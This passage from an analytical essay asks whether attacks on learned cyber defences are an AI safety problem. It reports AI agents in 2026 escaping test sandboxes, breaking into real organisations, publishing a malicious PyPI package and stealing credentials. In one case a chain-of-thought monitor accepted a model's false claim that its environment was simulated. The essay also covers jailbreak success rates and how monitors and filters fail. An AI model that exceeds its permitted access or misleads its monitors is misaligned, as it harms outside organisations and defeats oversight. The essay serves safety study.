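Several findings would change this ranking. Evasion would rank higher if one altered file could fool most vendors' learned detectors, since attackers would no longer have to search product by product. A poisoned update would rank lower if vendors compared each new model with an older one and released rules and models in stages. AI analysts would rank second if many companies let the same one act without approval. Concealment would rank higher if a single tool could learn any plant's normal behaviour from recordings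 and hide attacks at hundreds of plants. Erba and colleagues' autoencoder did this at one test site, and the 2026 attacks on US water facilities show that intruders can reach hundreds of sites.

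## Whether this is an AI safety problem

AI safety research studies how AI systems come to cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns powerful models that behave in ways their makers didn't want. Deceived spam filters and malware classifiers have mostly been the business of computer security. The case for counting them as an AI safety problem too rests on five premises:

1. Important systems depend on learned defences.
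2. Determined attackers can make these defences err.
3. Other layers of protection do not always catch the error.
4. Serious harm can follow.
5. The cause is a general weakness of learned systems, so better ordinary accuracy does not remove it.

If only the first four are true, this is a serious security problem that happens to involve machine learning. If the fifth is also true, the problem is connected to every other use of AI, including the systems meant to keep AI under control.

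### The first four premises

Showing that organisations depend on learned defences is harder than showing that they use them. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, states that defenders have used various kinds of AI for decades. An organisation depends on a model if something bad happens when the model fails. Gmail depended on its file-type model in this sense for at least one malicious PDF. The first Polish heating plant didn't depend on a learned model, because the alarm that saved it came from a simple rule about canary files.

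The second premise has the most experimental support, but it has been unclear whether real attackers bother with evasion. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which an attacker had built a laboratory where several AI agents searched published security research for techniques and tested malicious code against different security products. At least one real attacker thought evasion worth automating, although the attacker may have been trying to evade hand-written rules as much as learned models.

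Other layers clearly miss some attacks, and the plant experiments show how a hidden attack could lead to physical damage. But there is no public case in which someone fooled a learned cyber defence and serious physical harm followed. The lack of such a case doesn't refute the third and fourth premises, because they are only about what can happen, not how often it does.

The premises must also all be true of the same system. A spam filter easily satisfies the first two but rarely the fourth, and a water plant, which satisfies the fourth, may have no learned detector. An endpoint agent that guards critical machines and can cut them off the network is a better candidate, and organisations are creating more such agents as they adopt automatic response.

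### How AI safety researchers have treated robustness

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which shaped much of the early research agenda, is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. One of its five problems is distributional shift, where a system meets inputs unlike those it learned from. The paper mentions malicious attackers only as a related topic, alongside privacy and fairness. On this division, a malware classifier has a safety problem if it fails because ordinary software has changed, but a security problem if the cause is a criminal changing the malware.

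But the same paper mentions adversarial examples in its discussion of reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well on its training objective without doing what the designers wanted. If a neural network calculates the score, it may have blind spots like any other network. An agent trained to raise the score may find them without any criminal being involved.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats attacks as a safety problem. It divides ML safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness covers attacks as well as rare events, monitoring includes finding hidden backdoors, and systemic safety includes the use of machine learning in cyber defence. An intrusion detector with a planted backdoor would fall under robustness, monitoring and systemic safety.

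Researchers can put any topic on an agenda, so this doesn't establish the fifth premise. Establishing it requires evidence that a system can become extremely good at its task and still have the weakness.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose

The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

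The attacker wins by leading KataGo into blunders, not by playing Go well. Its most reliable method is a cyclic attack, in which KataGo surrounds some of the attacker's stones with a large ring of its own, wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, and loses all of it. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training of the attacker. Human experts could learn it and consistently beat the programs without a computer's help. KataGo's developers had no simple fix, because the core weakness persisted in versions trained to resist the attack.

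*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training the program on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness, training attacker and defender against each other over repeated rounds, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some of these stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack, so the defended programs had learned to resist particular examples of it but not the attack in general. McFadden and colleagues' Android detectors failed in much the same way when the attacker used code fragments that had been left out of the hardening.

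Robustness should be easy to achieve in Go. The rules never change, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the whole game consists of responding to an opponent. Malware authors have far more freedom. But the Go attackers could practise at length against a copy of their target, which many intruders can't do.

A little arithmetic helps to explain why accuracy doesn't settle the matter. Suppose each new variant of a malicious file has an independent chance $e$ of getting past a detector. The chance that at least one of $k$ variants gets past is

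$$1-(1-e)^k.$$

If $e$ is 1%, an attacker with 500 variants succeeds 99.3% of the time. A detector with a tenth of the error rate reduces this to 39%, but 5,000 variants bring it back to 99.3%. The better detector makes the attacker do ten times as much work, which helps against a person but may matter little against a program. Even this gain assumes that the improvement extends to the attacker's variants, and KataGo's great strength against normal opponents didn't extend to abnormal ones.

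### Whether stronger language models are more robust

Go programs are narrow, and language models might be different because they can reason about what they read. The evidence from 2025 is mixed. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that giving reasoning models more computing time often lowered the success rate of attacks, in many cases towards zero, though there were important exceptions. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, reports that without training to resist attack, larger models were only modestly and unreliably more robust. Such training improved robustness much more than increasing model size did for the same amount of computation.

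Defences for language models have also failed against attacks adapted to them, as defences for image classifiers did earlier. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do something its makers forbid). In the original tests of most of these defences, attacks had success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

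The 2026 results described earlier fit this picture. Cloudflare's leading models were harder to mislead with notices than some cheaper ones. But GLM-5.3 has strong cyber abilities and safeguards that are much easier to get past than Claude's. That difference seems to come more from work on the safeguards than from ability.

So the fifth premise, that ordinary accuracy does not remove the weakness, is true as stated. The stronger claim that more capable models are no harder to fool looks false for at least some attacks on language models.

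### Objections

Some doubts come from within the field. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues struggled to find a realistic security threat that matched the assumption in most papers that an attacker starts from a given image and may change it only imperceptibly. For example, someone who wants cars to ignore a stop sign can knock it over instead of subtly altering it. An attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter anything, because almost every model already gets some ordinary inputs wrong.

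This is a good objection to much research on images. It applies less to problem-space attacks, which start from the attacker's goal and require only that the file still works. The point about ordinary errors also slightly weakens the fifth premise, since a more accurate model leaves fewer ready-made mistakes for an attacker to use.

A second objection is that all this is ordinary cybersecurity. The objection is right about what most organisations should fix first. GAO describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check, without having to fool a learned model. The Polish attacks also support the objection on this point. But that doesn't make the two problems the same kind, because an engineer can fix a default password by replacing it, and a classifier's blind spots have no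 such fix.

Others accept that attacks on models matter but argue that accidents and attacks need different remedies. If a detector errs on one input in 10,000 and nobody is choosing the inputs, the operator can measure that rate, and halving it halves the harm. An attacker who finds an input that causes an error can send it every time. Testing on representative data therefore overstates how safe the detector is from attack, though it works well for accidents. This is a strong reason to test for accidents and attacks separately but a weaker reason to assign them to separate fields, because an AI agent under pressure to succeed can search for gaps in its controls as persistently as a criminal would.

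Finally, AI may favour defenders. GAO says it helps them find flaws in source code and work through large amounts of network data. If defenders found and fixed their detectors' errors faster than attackers could find them, the second premise would become less true in practice over time, although the underlying weakness would remain.

### Filters on AI models are detectors too

The misuse filters that AI companies put around their models to block dangerous requests and answers are learned detectors. They can miss an attack and let someone get dangerous help, or raise a false alarm and block a harmless question from a chemistry student.

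The trade-offs are also familiar. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), tested such filters on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an additional 0.38% of normal traffic, which would mean about 3,800 more refusals a day for a service with a million harmless daily requests, and required about 24% more computing. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four participants got through every level, one of them with a jailbreak that worked on all the questions.

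Attackers can exploit both a filter's misses and its false alarms. A criminal who wants help with an attack needs the filter to miss something, while the makers of the Hades packages wanted a false alarm. A stricter filter may therefore stop the criminal but help attackers who want false alarms.

Similar detectors monitor AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with access to tools and networks. A security team's usual alerts about odd logins or unexpected connections apply to an agent as much as to an intruder. AI companies add monitors, usually language models themselves, that review an agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October 2026 that the leading companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems for this monitoring in their test environments, according to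 CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Painter attributed this to the volume of data.

### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the kind of incident these monitors are for. That July, several of OpenAI's models got out of the environment meant to isolate them during tests of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had directed them to do this. Many were looking for answers to test problems they couldn't solve.

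Cyber defences built to catch human intruders detected AI agents at both companies. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but according to the software developer Simon Willison, it didn't yet know which model was responsible. Three days later, an OpenAI security alert about unusual use of credentials started the investigation that connected the two incidents. It isn't clear from either account whether the first detection came from a learned model or a hand-written rule.

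Neither OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors nor the filters that protect its public products were running during these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used the investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and it may still miss new kinds of attack. An alert alone would not have been enough either. One team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise what it meant.

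Responders at OpenAI must now pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and the company eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown with no person involved. The earlier comparison of harms supports automation more strongly here than at a water utility, because wrongly halting an experiment wastes some computing time and delays a researcher, while wrongly halting a pump may cut off a town's water.

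OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had each broken into real organisations' systems during exercises that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The usual misuse filters were switched off so the tests would measure the models' full ability. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

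Claude Mythos 5's behaviour worried Anthropic most. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, whose security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. That check let the package steal the company's credentials, which the model used to go further into the company's systems.

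In July Anthropic said these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models seemed to believe that everything around them was simulated. Anthropic later withdrew part of that view, concluding that Mythos 5 had tended to interpret strong evidence that the internet was real in whatever way let it continue. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

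Anthropic then tested which of its detectors would have caught the three incidents.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that can block actions as they happen | Reliably caught this kind of behaviour |
| Misuse filter for cyberattacks, from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filter for dangerous actions by coding agents | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the others |

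The last row matters most for the fifth premise. The monitor, a learned detector, failed because it accepted the model's false claim that the environment was simulated and concluded that no real harm was taking place. Malware authors try to achieve the same thing when they tell an AI analyst that their code only generates prime numbers. But this claim arose by accident. No outsider had planted it, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to hide what it did.

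One monitor's failure in a retrospective test is limited evidence, and at least two of the other detectors would have caught the same incident. But those detectors also use machine learning, and nobody in these tests was trying to fool them. An agent that tried to fool them, or one that an attacker had taken over, would be a harder test.

The base-rate problem also makes such incidents hard to find. After its first search missed a fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Automatic checks for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Reading those 9.2 million transcripts at a minute each would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work, so Painter's explanation for the reliance on AI monitors is plausible. That reliance also means that an error shared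 by the monitors could leave an incident undiscovered. CyberScoop reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened that summer. Anthropic's search found far fewer serious cases, but it covered only one company and relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour.

Better-behaved models would leave fewer harmful actions for the monitors to catch. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still often enough that a company needs detectors that work.

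### Where guidance and law draw the line

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It uses the US government's term "super intelligence" for such systems. Much of the advice would also apply to any network that an intruder has entered. It advises companies to give agents only the access they need, restrict their connections, and assume that the agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The two practices on detection are to monitor for unexpected activity and to validate and secure the monitors themselves.

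The agencies also separate accidents from attacks. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. If a prompt injection or deliberate backdoor made the agent act, the agencies count the action as instructed by the attacker, and they don't treat such an attack as the main cause of a control incident. The distinction helps investigators, because retraining the model may fix the cause of an accident, while closing off the attacker's route may fix the cause of an attack. It helps responders less during an incident, because they need to stop the agent before they can find out why it is misbehaving.

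Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned components and inputs designed to make a model err (evasion). These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as machinery and medical devices.

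These duties wouldn't apply to most of the detectors attacked in the experiments. Under Recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components of critical infrastructure. Recitals guide how courts read a law and don't create duties, but this one is explicit. For example, two models at a waterworks might read the same pressure sensors. One warns of burst pipes and would probably count as a safety component, so its maker would have to plan for falsified readings. The other looks only for intruders, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it on this ground, even though it is the model an intruder has most reason to deceive. A product that did both jobs wouldn't be excluded, because it wouldn't be intended solely for cybersecurity.

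The exclusion is defensible because a failed intrusion detector usually harms nobody unless an intruder is present and other protections also fail, and because heavy duties could delay the updates that security products need. The EU also regulates security software through its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets rules for handling vulnerabilities in digital products. Those rules suit flaws that an engineer can identify and patch, but it is much less clear whether a malware classifier's blind spot counts as a vulnerability of this kind.
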